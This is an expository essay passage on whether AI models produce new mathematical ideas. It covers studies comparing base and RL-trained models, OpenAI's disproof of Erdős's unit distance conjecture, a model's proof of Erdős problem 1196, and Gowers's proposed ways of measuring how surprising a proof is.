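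Zhang and colleagues then looked for the decisions that did explain it. They let the base model write except where its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, and there they used the trained model's choice. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2 percent. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5 percent, so the benefit depends on where such words appear.

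With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6 percent, the trained model 61.4 percent and the hybrid 67.5 percent. The hybrid's lead is statistically clear over the trained model but not over the base model. The trained model had thus learned decisions that could help with problems it failed to solve itself, so its own pass@256 understates what training contributed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that training created solutions the base model could never have reached.

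### Likely steps, unlikely solutions

A base model can be very unlikely to reach a solution even if it is fairly likely to get each step right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a problem with several steps that must all be right. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, as in LeCun's argument about compounding errors. Five steps at 0.3 each have a combined probability of 0.0024, so the model needs about 285 attempts for an even chance of success. If training raises each step to 0.7, the combined probability becomes 0.17 and four attempts are enough. The effect is much greater for longer solutions. Twenty steps at 0.3 have a surprisal of only 1.7 bits each but 35 bits together, so an even chance requires about 20 billion attempts. At 0.7 per step, it requires about 870. These figures exaggerate the difficulty because they ignore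 self-correction and alternative solutions, but they show how training can make a solution much easier to find without teaching any new step.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea on four invented algebraic systems, which no model could have memorised. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. After training, the models could solve some chains that had been practically unsolvable for them, but they did worse on certain other problems.

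Training on the steps matters because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training cannot push past a model's limits because the problems that most need new reasoning produce no reward. In eight attempts, a step with a probability of 0.3 has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while the five-step solution has only a 2 percent chance. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues gave each training problem about 230 attempts. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have had about a 2 percent chance of appearing at least once, unless practice on other problems had made it more likely.

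The clearest evidence of a new ability would be success on a task where the base model scores zero even after many attempts. Brown and colleagues found that all eight models in the Pythia family failed every competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts. But a score near zero can have a trivial cause, such as unfinished answers. One small Qwen base model that Yang tested failed to finish 78 percent of its attempts. A trained version scored 26 points higher with one attempt and 38 points higher with 128, perhaps largely because it had learned to finish its answers.

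Zero successes also don't mean zero probability. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts any of them would eventually write any proof. By that standard no training could create a new solution, so the question only makes sense for a stated number of attempts. Wang and colleagues count a problem as practically solvable if the success rate is at least 1 in 8, and as out of reach if it is below about 1 in 43, the highest rate that is plausible after 128 straight failures. The five-step solution at 0.3 per step is out of reach by this definition, although 128 attempts would have about a 27 percent chance of finding it. The choice of threshold hardly matters for the twenty-step solution, because a program can easily check 870 attempts but nobody will check 20 billion.

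## The counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture

Open problems are a better test of whether a model can find an idea that would surprise everyone than benchmark problems, whose answers somebody already knows. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI also published a version of the model's reasoning trace and a chart of how often the model succeeds. In a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplified the proof and commented on it individually. These documents give some evidence of how much the idea surprised experts and how unlikely it was under the model's own distribution.

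### Points one unit apart

The problem is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives $n-1$ pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs of points at distance 1. At a spacing of 1/5, a point has 12 others at distance 1, because 25 is both $0^2+5^2$ and $3^2+4^2$. At a spacing of $1/\sqrt{65}$ it has 16, because 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$. If the spacing is too fine, many of these neighbours fall outside the grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports that a 16-by-16 grid has 976 pairs at a spacing of 1/5 and 912 at $1/\sqrt{65}$.

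With the best spacing for each $n$, the number of pairs grows like

$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

where $c$ is a constant that can come as close as one likes to $\log 2\approx 0.69$. The exponent falls towards 1 very slowly. At $c=0.69$ it is about 1.26 for a million points and 1.13 for $10^{100}$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the exponent must approach 1 for every arrangement as $n$ grows. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is $n^{4/3}$. To disprove the conjecture, someone had to find arrangements of ever more points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero.

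Most experts believed Erdős. Nobody had improved on his grid in almost 80 years, and a 2023 result showed that the conjecture holds for almost every other way of measuring distance in the plane. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had the further reason that the conjecture would imply a related claim, already proved, about the number of different distances between points. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, but most people who worked on the problem tried to prove the conjecture.

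### How the grid gets its neighbours

The grid is easier to generalise when its points are written as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Multiplying $a+bi$ by its conjugate, $a-bi$, gives $a^2+b^2$, its squared distance from zero. Some ordinary primes, such as $5=(2+i)(2-i)$ and $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$, split into two conjugate Gaussian integers.

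Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance $\sqrt{65}$ from zero. For example, $(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i$ and $(2+i)(3-2i)=8-i$. There are four such products, and together with their rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees they make up the 16 neighbours. Each additional prime that splits doubles the number of neighbours.

Terence Tao uses this doubling to explain the exponent in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new. Suppose that the construction uses $t$ primes, each of size about $T$. A point then has roughly $2^t$ neighbours at distance $T^{t/2}$, and the grid needs about $n=T^t$ points for a circle of that radius to fit. The number of neighbours per point is therefore about

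$$2^t=n^{\log 2/\log T}$$

The gain depends only on the size of the primes. There are few small primes, so a larger grid has to use larger ones. As $T$ grows, $\log 2/\log T$ shrinks to zero, so Erdős's exponent falls towards 1.

### More factors from the same primes

OpenAI's model avoided larger primes by getting more factors out of small ones. A number field is a set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. The smallest field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2. The numbers $a+bi+c\sqrt3+di\sqrt3$, where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are fractions, form a field of degree 4. In this field 13 splits into four factors instead of two. They form two conjugate pairs, so 13 alone gives four ways to choose one factor from each pair.

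In a suitable field of degree $D$, each prime splits into $D/2$ conjugate pairs, so $t$ primes give $2^{Dt/2}$ choices. The construction needs about $T^{Dt/2}$ points, so the gain is still $n^{\log 2/\log T}$. But $n$ can now grow while $T$ stays the same, because the model kept the primes fixed and raised the degree, instead of adding primes in a field of fixed degree as Erdős did.

This estimate ignores some problems that come with a high degree. Numbers in most fields do not factor uniquely into primes. Mathematicians restore unique factorisation with "ideals", which behave like numbers but need not correspond to any single one. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, and dividing one ideal by another in the same class gives an actual number. Too many classes could therefore cancel the gain. The discriminant, which measures how widely spaced the field's version of the whole numbers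 is, can also grow too fast.

The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues uses a single prime. Let $f$ be half the degree of the field $K$ and $h(K)$ its number of classes. If each factor of the prime can appear up to $k$ times, there are $(k+1)^f$ products to choose from. At least one class must contain a share of $1/h(K)$ of them, and comparing products within that class gives

$$|U|\ \ge\ \frac{(k+1)^f}{h(K)}$$

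where $U$ is a set of numbers of absolute value 1. In the Gaussian case, one such number is $(2+i)/(2-i)=(3+4i)/5$, which is a step of exactly one unit on the grid with spacing 1/5.

The proof works if the discriminant is at most $r^{2f}$ for some fixed $r$, however high the degree. The number of classes is then at most $r^{2f}$ too, so $U$ has at least $((k+1)/r^2)^f$ members. For any fixed $k$ greater than $r^2 - 1$, this number grows exponentially with $f$. Fields with such small discriminants exist in "infinite class field towers", endless sequences in which each field contains the one before. Number theorists have known about these towers for decades. In Alon and colleagues' example, the prime 101 splits completely at every level.

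The last step turns a high-dimensional grid into points in the plane. Each number in the field has $f$ complex values, because one can replace a root such as $\sqrt3$ with $-\sqrt3$. With these values as coordinates, a scaled-down copy of the field's whole numbers forms a regular grid in a space of $2f$ real dimensions. The construction takes the grid points whose coordinates all have absolute value at most $R$ and plots only the first coordinate of each, which no two grid points share.

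In the fields the model used, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding a member of $U$ to a grid point therefore moves every coordinate by exactly one unit, including the plotted one. If a grid point's coordinates are all at most $R-1$ in absolute value, all $|U|$ of its neighbours are in the selected region. Both $|U|$ and the number of points grow exponentially with $f$, so $|U|$ is at least a fixed power of the number of points.

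That power can be tiny. The simplified example gives an exponent of about $1+6\times10^{-38}$, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The original proof did not specify an exponent. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton and one of the nine mathematicians, soon obtained 1.014, and by early July the record was about 1.0358. Taken at face value, the formulas imply that even with this exponent, the new construction has more unit distances than Erdős's grid only when $n$ has over 100 million digits. Drawing small examples would have discouraged anyone looking for a counterexample. One arrangement of 1,345 points that Understanding AI built in a similar way has 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

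### Why the natural generalisation fails

Mathematicians knew that the grid consisted of Gaussian integers, so other number fields are an obvious thing to try. In the companion paper, Sawin explains why trying them would probably not have improved on Erdős's bound. The natural approach is to fix one new field and take points from larger and larger regions. To get the most neighbours, one uses all the field's splitting primes up to some limit. A generalisation of the prime number theorem implies that, for a high enough limit, every field has about the same number of these primes, so the calculation gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one chose.

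Someone who tried fields of degree 4, 8 and 16 would get the same bound each time, with no hint that a sequence of fields of increasing degree could do better. Sawin also considered the smaller terms in the calculation, but they make one field better at some sizes and another better at others, so they don't suggest trying higher degrees either.

Keeping the primes fixed looks even worse by itself. In a single field, a fixed set of primes with fixed powers gives each point a limited number of neighbours, so the number of pairs grows only in proportion to $n$. The two changes help only together. A search that keeps whatever improves the score, as AlphaEvolve does, would not have kept either change alone.

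There was a partial route, though. Work with Anthropic's Mythos model later produced an intermediate construction with

$$n^{1+c/\log\log\log n}$$

pairs, as Tao describes on What's new. It uses fields generated by $i$ and the square roots of many primes, and raises the degree and the number of splitting primes together. The extra logarithm makes the exponent fall more slowly than Erdős's, so this is a visible improvement, and it needs no class field towers. Tao can easily imagine a history in which someone found this construction first and then refined it into the one that OpenAI's model found. The route was therefore less hidden than Sawin's argument alone suggests, although it still required someone to let the degree grow.

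### What the published trace shows

The public trace, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, is a rewritten summary that the announcement describes as abridged, so its wording, order and emphasis may differ from what the model wrote. OpenAI did not release the model's original output, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

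The summary begins by comparing the conjecture with the exact growth rate of Erdős's grid and considering whether the conjecture's wording leaves a loophole. There it examines a stricter version than the usual one, with an upper limit of $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$. The intermediate construction would have disproved that version.

A later passage in the trace is about the best possible arrangements of points. Requiring certain pairs to be one unit apart gives a set of polynomial equations. If these equations have a solution, they have one whose coordinates lie in a number field, but the degree of that field may be enormous. The passage includes the suggestion that this large degree could be a source of counterexamples instead of just an annoyance, and the remark that number fields "deserve a closer look".

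This line of thought avoids the obstacle Sawin describes, which is that someone who starts from the grid and changes the field sees no benefit from a higher degree. It starts from the best possible arrangements, which means considering very high degrees from the outset. If the summary preserves the original order, the model may have reached high-degree fields without first trying the generalisation that fails.

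Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, reports that well over half of the thoughts in the trace were attempts to construct a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics until it wrote a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", which contained the crucial idea. From there it worked methodically towards the proof.

That paragraph is the best candidate for a leap, but Shankar's account is a judgment from reading. Measuring how much the paragraph raised the probability of success would require resampling from just before and just after it, as Bogdan and colleagues did with much shorter traces. The probability might have started to rise earlier, perhaps when the trace turned to number fields, or stayed low until the model found that suitable towers exist. Outside researchers could not run this test because OpenAI had released neither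 the model nor the original trace.

The model's context also contained more than its own reasoning. Three OpenAI researchers said in the company's podcast *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem* that the model could search the web and run code. It began by looking up the word "unit" in the Cambridge Dictionary. Victor Wang, who co-wrote the companion paper, thinks the trace shows that the model probably used work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on towers in which infinitely many primes split. If one of their papers was in the model's context, using their theorem would be a fairly predictable step, but applying it to distances in the plane would be much less predictable.

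### Success in about half of the runs

OpenAI had given the model a selection of Erdős's problems to test its limits. Two internal models solved the unit distance problem correctly. After checking the first proof, OpenAI ran the problem repeatedly with different amounts of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while generating an answer. The researchers said in the podcast that accuracy rises with thinking time and reaches almost 50 percent. Understanding AI stresses that the model fails in half of its runs even with the most compute.

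At a success rate of 50 percent, finding a solution in a single run has a surprisal of 1 bit. By the formula for pass@k, two independent runs would find a solution 75 percent of the time, and seven would find one 99 percent of the time. The published solution was therefore not a rare accident of sampling. OpenAI included the chart in its original announcement, so the test runs are very unlikely to have copied the published proof.

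A repeatable result can still depend on an improbable step if the run has many places where that step could occur, as with the thirty places in the earlier example. If a run had 1,000 such places, and taking up the idea always led to a proof, a probability of about 0.0007 (10.5 bits) at each place would be enough for half of all runs to succeed. At the same probability per place, 29 percent of runs would succeed if they were half as long, and 75 percent if they were twice as long.

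A rising success rate fits this account, but the rate could also rise because short runs find the idea and then have no room to work out the proof. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have to record when the idea first appears in each run, including failed runs.

OpenAI singled out this problem because its models had solved it, so the 50 percent figure does not show how often the same model would solve other open problems of similar difficulty. Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the companion paper that the result leaves out the times AI claimed a proof and was wrong. Smithsonian magazine quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, who complains that OpenAI disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources. The researchers said in the podcast that a note on OpenAI's website includes the original prompt, but they did not say how much computing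 the model used.

OpenAI's researchers first had the model check its own proof, then asked Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, two mathematicians at the company, to check it. Sawhney and Sellke at first thought the proof had to be wrong because the problem was so famous, but after a day they had found no mistake. Outside experts then confirmed the proof. Wang notes that the checking went smoothly partly because a complete argument takes only a few pages, and that fewer people might have been willing to check a longer one.

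### Whether people could have found it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to find the counterexample. They had to spend a lot of time on the conjecture, seriously try to disprove it, believe that Erdős's construction was worth extending to other number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems supply the towers. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, one in 10,000 would meet all four. As with the multi-step problems in the previous section, the combination can be very unlikely even if no single condition is.

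The real chance may have been even lower, because few people who knew the right theory were working on the problem. Shankar and Wood, both number theorists, had never heard of the problem before OpenAI's model solved it. Gowers had thought about it a little but never considered that the conjecture might be false, and he says he lacks the background to assess the new construction in detail.

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto came much closer. He had briefly looked for a counterexample, using a varying family of number fields of limited degree. He considered raising the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Such a construction involves many choices, including how large to make the primes and the region and how much splitting to require, and it is hard to keep a sense of which will work. He suggests that models have an advantage because they can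 explore such constructions for longer without being overwhelmed. Scientific American similarly says that people looking for a counterexample would have been unlikely to pursue such a tedious approach without some sign of success.

Tsimerman's experience shows that coming up with an idea and believing in it enough to pursue it are separate difficulties. The thought of raising the degree was not at all improbable for him, but he would have been surprised to learn that it worked.

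Wood believes the nine experts would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, and if they had spent as much time on it as they spent studying the model's solution. But she adds that nobody had any reason to assemble them. Nobody can test her claim now that the experts know the answer, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Her scenario also removes two of the obstacles Bloom identified, because the group would have been looking for a counterexample and would have included the right specialists.

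The speed of later work supports her to some extent. Sawin found a better exponent and saw that one splitting prime was enough, where the model had used several. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Experts could evidently do a lot with the idea once they had it, but this does not show how likely they were to think of it.

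Shankar gives the model more credit than Wood does. He finds the proof very human in style but extremely ingenious, and concludes that models can have original ideas and carry them out. He observes that fixing a prime and varying the field is a familiar change of perspective in some parts of number theory. Using a tower of fields in a problem about the plane is much less familiar. Mathematicians had already used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings, but those problems involve many dimensions from the start, so high-dimensional grids are a natural tool for them.

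Shankar calls the idea original because nobody had successfully applied it to this problem, while Wood considers what a well-chosen group could have done with existing knowledge. Both could be right if the solution combines known methods in a new way, as the OpenAI researchers say it does. One of them said that some abandoned ideas in the trace were quite creative, but that nobody had yet clearly seen a model generate completely new ideas from scratch.

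All nine mathematicians commented at OpenAI's request, which may have influenced who took part. Tsimerman announced in July that he was leaving academia to work for the company.

### Measuring a proof by the hints it needs

To quantify such disagreements, Gowers proposes measuring a proof's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest sequence of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. He and his research group at Cambridge informally call this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of a text's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the text.

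An expert could always do without a hint of $k$ bits by trying all $2^k$ possible hints. Gowers therefore suggests a measure more like

$$2^k+t$$

where $t$ is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof with the right hint. He accepts that this still leaves out the time spent exploring wrong hints. If each wrong hint took a week to rule out, trying every 4-bit hint would take 16 weeks and trying every 10-bit hint almost 20 years. Persistence of the kind Tsimerman describes is, in these terms, a willingness to try more hints.

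To keep the measure from depending on wording, Gowers imagines a book that translates strings of bits into hints and gives the shortest strings to the hints that are most often useful. He then adjusts the length for surprise, because a hint with a short string can still be very unexpected for the problem at hand. The adjusted length is close to surprisal with an expert as the predictor, so the values of successive hints can be added together.

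Gowers discusses three hints for the unit distance problem. The simplest is to look for a counterexample. This might take one bit in the book, since the only alternative is to look for a proof. But he and most others thought the conjecture was probably true, so the hint was worth more than one bit to them. For an expert who gave a disproof a 5 percent chance, it would be worth 4.3 bits.

Another hint is to generalise the best known construction. This is routine advice in mathematics, so the hint should be short. Gowers thinks it would take an expert a long way, because the grid consists of Gaussian integers and other number fields are the natural generalisation. Sawin's argument shows where the expert would then get stuck.

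Sawin suggested a third hint for that point, which was to try number fields of increasing degree while limiting the size of the prime factors. This should be the most valuable of the three hints because it specifies both changes, each of which fails without the other. Gowers thinks the hint is shorter in context than it looks, since number fields are already under discussion by then. Even with this hint, Sawin doubted that the rest of the proof would be a mere exercise.

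Gowers assigns no numbers to the hints, so I use invented ones to illustrate how the total is calculated. Suppose an expert gives a disproof a 5 percent chance, would choose to generalise the grid one time in eight, and would then think of the third hint one time in 64. The hints are worth 4.3, 3 and 6 bits, or about 13 in total, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 10,000. Gowers's impression is that the actual total is fairly small, even after allowing for surprise, because much of what the proof needs was already in the literature.

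The intermediate construction could shorten the search without changing the total number of bits, just as AlphaEvolve needs fewer attempts when each improvement raises the score by itself. If the third hint consisted of two 3-bit hints, an expert who saw progress after the first would have 16 possibilities to try instead of 64.

A model can take the expert's place in this test. Understanding AI reports that, after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. This fits Gowers's view that the necessary hints are short. Measuring GPT-5.5's success rate with no hint and with each of the three hints would give stronger evidence, because the increase over the no-hint rate would show how much each hint helped that model.

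Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed much longer hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about distinct distances, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. When he first heard OpenAI's news, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the unit distance conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. He was relieved to learn it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he expected a proof to require a major new idea. He calls this comparison wild speculation.

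He was also unsure whether models search through possible hints less efficiently than people do. He saw no obvious sign of this in the trace, but cautioned that a lot of thought might lie behind each written step. If so, the model considered more possibilities than the trace shows.

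## Proofs by methods experts had not tried

Before Gowers guessed that proofs would be harder for models to find than counterexamples, a model had proved a conjecture that specialists had failed to prove for 60 years. In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the conjecture, which is problem 1196 on Bloom's website. A thread started by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, reproduces the prompt, which included an instruction not to search the internet and a warning that the argument might need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements". The model produced a correct proof after 80 minutes of reasoning.

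### Numbers that do not divide one another

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of its members divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100. Erdős measured the size of a primitive set $A$ by

$$f(A)=\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{a\log a}$$

Jared Lichtman of Stanford University proved in 2022 that the set of all primes has the largest possible value, about 1.64. In 1966, Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that the maximum falls towards 1 if the set contains only large numbers. The maximum can't fall below 1, because the set of all products of exactly $k$ primes has a value that approaches 1 as $k$ grows. Lichtman had lowered the upper bound for sets of large numbers to about 1.399.

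The new proof can be explained with random sequences in which each number divides the one before, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. Of any two numbers in such a sequence, one divides the other, so the sequence can contain at most one member of a primitive set $A$. The probabilities that each member of $A$ appears in the sequence therefore add up to at most 1. If every large number $n$ appeared with a probability of about $1/(n\log n)$, these probabilities would add up to about $f(A)$, and the conjecture would follow.

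According to Tao's blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), much of the earlier work implicitly used one such process. It always divides by the largest prime factor, so 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. It hits $n$ with probability about $0.56/(n\log P(n))$, where $P(n)$ is the largest prime factor of $n$. Since $P(n)$ is at most $n$, this probability is at least $0.56/(n\log n)$, which shows only that $f(A)$ is at most $1/0.56$, or about 1.78. Lichtman refined this approach to get the bound of 1.399.

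The model's proof gives every prime factor a chance. It uses the von Mangoldt function $\Lambda(q)$, which equals $\log p$ if $q$ is a power of a prime $p$ and zero otherwise. Number theorists have long known that

$$\sum_{q\mid n}\Lambda(q)=\log n$$

where the sum runs over the divisors of $n$. One can therefore divide $n$ by $q$ with probability $\Lambda(q)/\log n$, and the probabilities will add up to 1. From 12, the process moves to 6 with a probability of 28 percent, to 4 with 44 percent and to 3 with 28 percent.

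To see why this removes the loss, suppose that the process hits each number $m$ with probability $1/(m\log m)$. The probability of arriving at $n$ from one of its multiples $nq$ is then

$$\sum_q \frac{1}{nq\log(nq)}\cdot\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log(nq)}\approx\frac1n\int_0^\infty\frac{du}{(\log n+u)^2}=\frac{1}{n\log n}$$

where $u$ stands for $\log q$. The weights $1/(n\log n)$ thus reproduce themselves almost exactly from one step to the next. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, the paper that Price, Lichtman, Tao and five others wrote about the result, turn this into a proof that $f(A)$ exceeds 1 by at most a constant times $1/\log x$ if every member of $A$ is at least $x$.

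### The move that earlier researchers shared

Tao says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that people who worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He thinks the problem may have been easier than expected and that experts had a kind of mental block. Accounts differ about what the wrong turn was. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes it as starting from Erdős's probabilistic framing. This is confusing because the new proof is also easiest to explain with probabilities.

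In the discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao gives a better explanation, that earlier arguments kept track of a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new ones use all its prime factors. He had first suggested that earlier work moved the problem into a continuous setting, but another participant objected that Erdős's argument and Lichtman's were already discrete. Lichtman agreed with the explanation about prime factors, and had been heading in a similar direction by a much harder route. His earlier proof had brought in the second-largest prime factor, and he had long wanted to extend it to the largest $k$, but this led to a complicated optimisation problem in $k$ dimensions.

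The model's method was new in combining two known tools to study primitive sets. One was random chains, which combinatorialists have used since the 1960s to study families of sets in which none contains another. The other was the elementary formula for $\log n$. Alexeev and colleagues believe researchers had overlooked this combination since Erdős's first paper on primitive sets in 1935. The method later settled several other conjectures, including a corrected form of one by Banks and Martin. Their original version allowed numbers built from any set of primes, but it is false if the set includes 2. The new proof covers all sets of odd primes. The method also gave a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem.

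Lichtman called the argument a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. He also described the raw output as "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. A participant in the forum noted that AI-generated proofs often dwell on routine steps and do not stress the most original ones. A reader may therefore have to know the field to notice that a proof contains an original step.

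### How likely the model was to find it

The public summary of the model's reasoning doesn't show where the key formula came from. A forum participant who read it found that the model considered random chains early, abandoned them, looked for counterexamples and then returned to random chains with different weights. The summary never mentions the von Mangoldt function, which is central to the proof. The participant wanted to know why the model had kept this idea while dropping so many others.

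The research group Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. By Tao's quick reading, eight runs claimed a proof. One of the other two had stopped after two minutes. Almost all the runs used random chains, but none highlighted the von Mangoldt process. Two built their chains differently, by attaching random clocks to the prime factors.

If the eight claims were correct, a proof of the conjecture had a surprisal of only about 0.3 bits for this model. The version that Price received was less common, but several other runs reached an equivalent formula. Random sampling therefore contributed very little of the surprise, and nearly all of it came from experts not having thought to try the method. As with the unit distance problem, the success rate is weak evidence about other problems, because Arb Research chose this one after a model had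 solved it. According to the same forum discussion, people had run thousands of attempts on Erdős's problems and mostly reported the successes.

Even the choice of formula may have been less lucky than it looked. Removing one prime at a time is a natural alternative, but the simplest weights for that process contain extra factors that would spoil the proof. If the weights of a number's divisors must add up to $\log n$ for every $n$, the von Mangoldt function is the only solution. When one participant tried to reconstruct the proof with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model strongly favoured $\log n$ as the total because it simplified the sums. The difficult step was to look for a random chain, which was routine for the model.

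### Gowers's explanation of what models do well

In May, Gowers raised his estimate of models' abilities after one produced what he considered PhD-level research in about an hour (*A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems in mathematics and computer science. Gowers called the solutions extraordinarily impressive, but noticed that nearly all of AI's most famous results had been examples or counterexamples (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, 2026).

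He doubted that models have a special talent for statements of the form "there exists". Vinogradov's theorem is that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, there exists a number beyond which this always holds, yet nobody would call the theorem a counterexample. Mathematicians proving general theorems also search for things that exist, such as a property that links the assumptions to the conclusion.

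His own explanation was that models know a great deal of mathematics and can make many attempts quickly, so they should do well on problems where one can try many ideas, none of them especially new, until one works. Some ways of finding examples work this way, such as testing standard objects or choosing an object at random. Experts' reactions gave his explanation some support. Experts were often amazed by a solution at first, then decided that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint.

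Gowers thought people might still be better at pruning, which means judging early that a line of thought is not worth pursuing. Suppose a proof takes 12 decisions with ten options each. An exhaustive search would have to consider $10^{12}$ combinations, but a mathematician who could reject eight of the ten options each time would have to consider only $2^{12}$, or 4,096. If the proof takes three decisions, there are only 1,000 combinations, and a fast computer can check them all without the mathematician's judgement.

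He gave two reasons why models might be slow to learn this ability. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts that led to them, so readers cannot learn from them which directions looked promising and which turned out to be useless. And a system that can explore many dead ends has less need to avoid them. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often wrote that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without obvious progress.

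The first reason is weaker for models trained with reinforcement learning, because they learn from many failed attempts of their own as well as successful ones. Gowers noted that people learn research mainly by doing it, and he suggested penalising models for exploring too many dead ends. He expected models to improve quickly and did not claim that they would never learn to prune.

A model that solves a problem on its first attempt may still have searched a lot, because a single attempt can contain many abandoned ideas. Gowers reports in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

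### The cap-set test

Gowers said he would be confident that models had cleared this hurdle if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem did. The problem is to find how large a cap set can be in a grid with $n$ dimensions and three positions in each, which has $3^n$ points. A cap set is a set of these points with no three on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid.

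Before 2016, the best upper bounds were below $3^n$ by a factor only slightly larger than $n$. Mathematicians had proved them with long arguments from Fourier analysis, which breaks a set down into waves. Then Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach found a new method for a related problem, and Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt used it to show that a cap set has at most about $2.756^n$ points. In 1,000 dimensions, this lowered the maximum share of the grid that a cap set could fill from roughly a thousandth to less than one part in $10^{36}$.

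The proof takes only a few pages. Number the positions 0, 1 and 2, and do arithmetic modulo 3, so that $2+1=0$. Three different points $x$, $y$ and $z$ lie on a line exactly when their coordinates add up to zero in every dimension. The polynomial

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-(x_i+y_i+z_i)^2\big)$$

is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Within a cap set, it is therefore 1 only when $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the same point. Its degree is $2n$, so in every term at least one of the three points contributes a degree of at most $2n/3$. There are fewer than $2.756^n$ ways to form such a low-degree contribution, and a result from linear algebra shows that a cap set can have at most three times as many points.

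Gowers said he was surprised because the proof far surpassed the earlier bounds, its method was unlike anything he had considered trying, and a flurry of work followed as people discovered what else the method could do. He added that a proof of this kind should be hard to find by accident and should seem natural in hindsight.

The proof of problem 1196 has several of these features, but Tao's view that the problem was easier than expected counts against it. Gowers acknowledges that the test is limited because a surprising idea may come from an obscure paper in the training data. The test also uses an expert as the predictor, so a pass would show that the expert had not foreseen the method, but not whether the model found it by good judgement or extensive search.

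### The October release

OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 percent, as counterexamples. Most of the results are general proofs. OpenAI lists 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Within days, it withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

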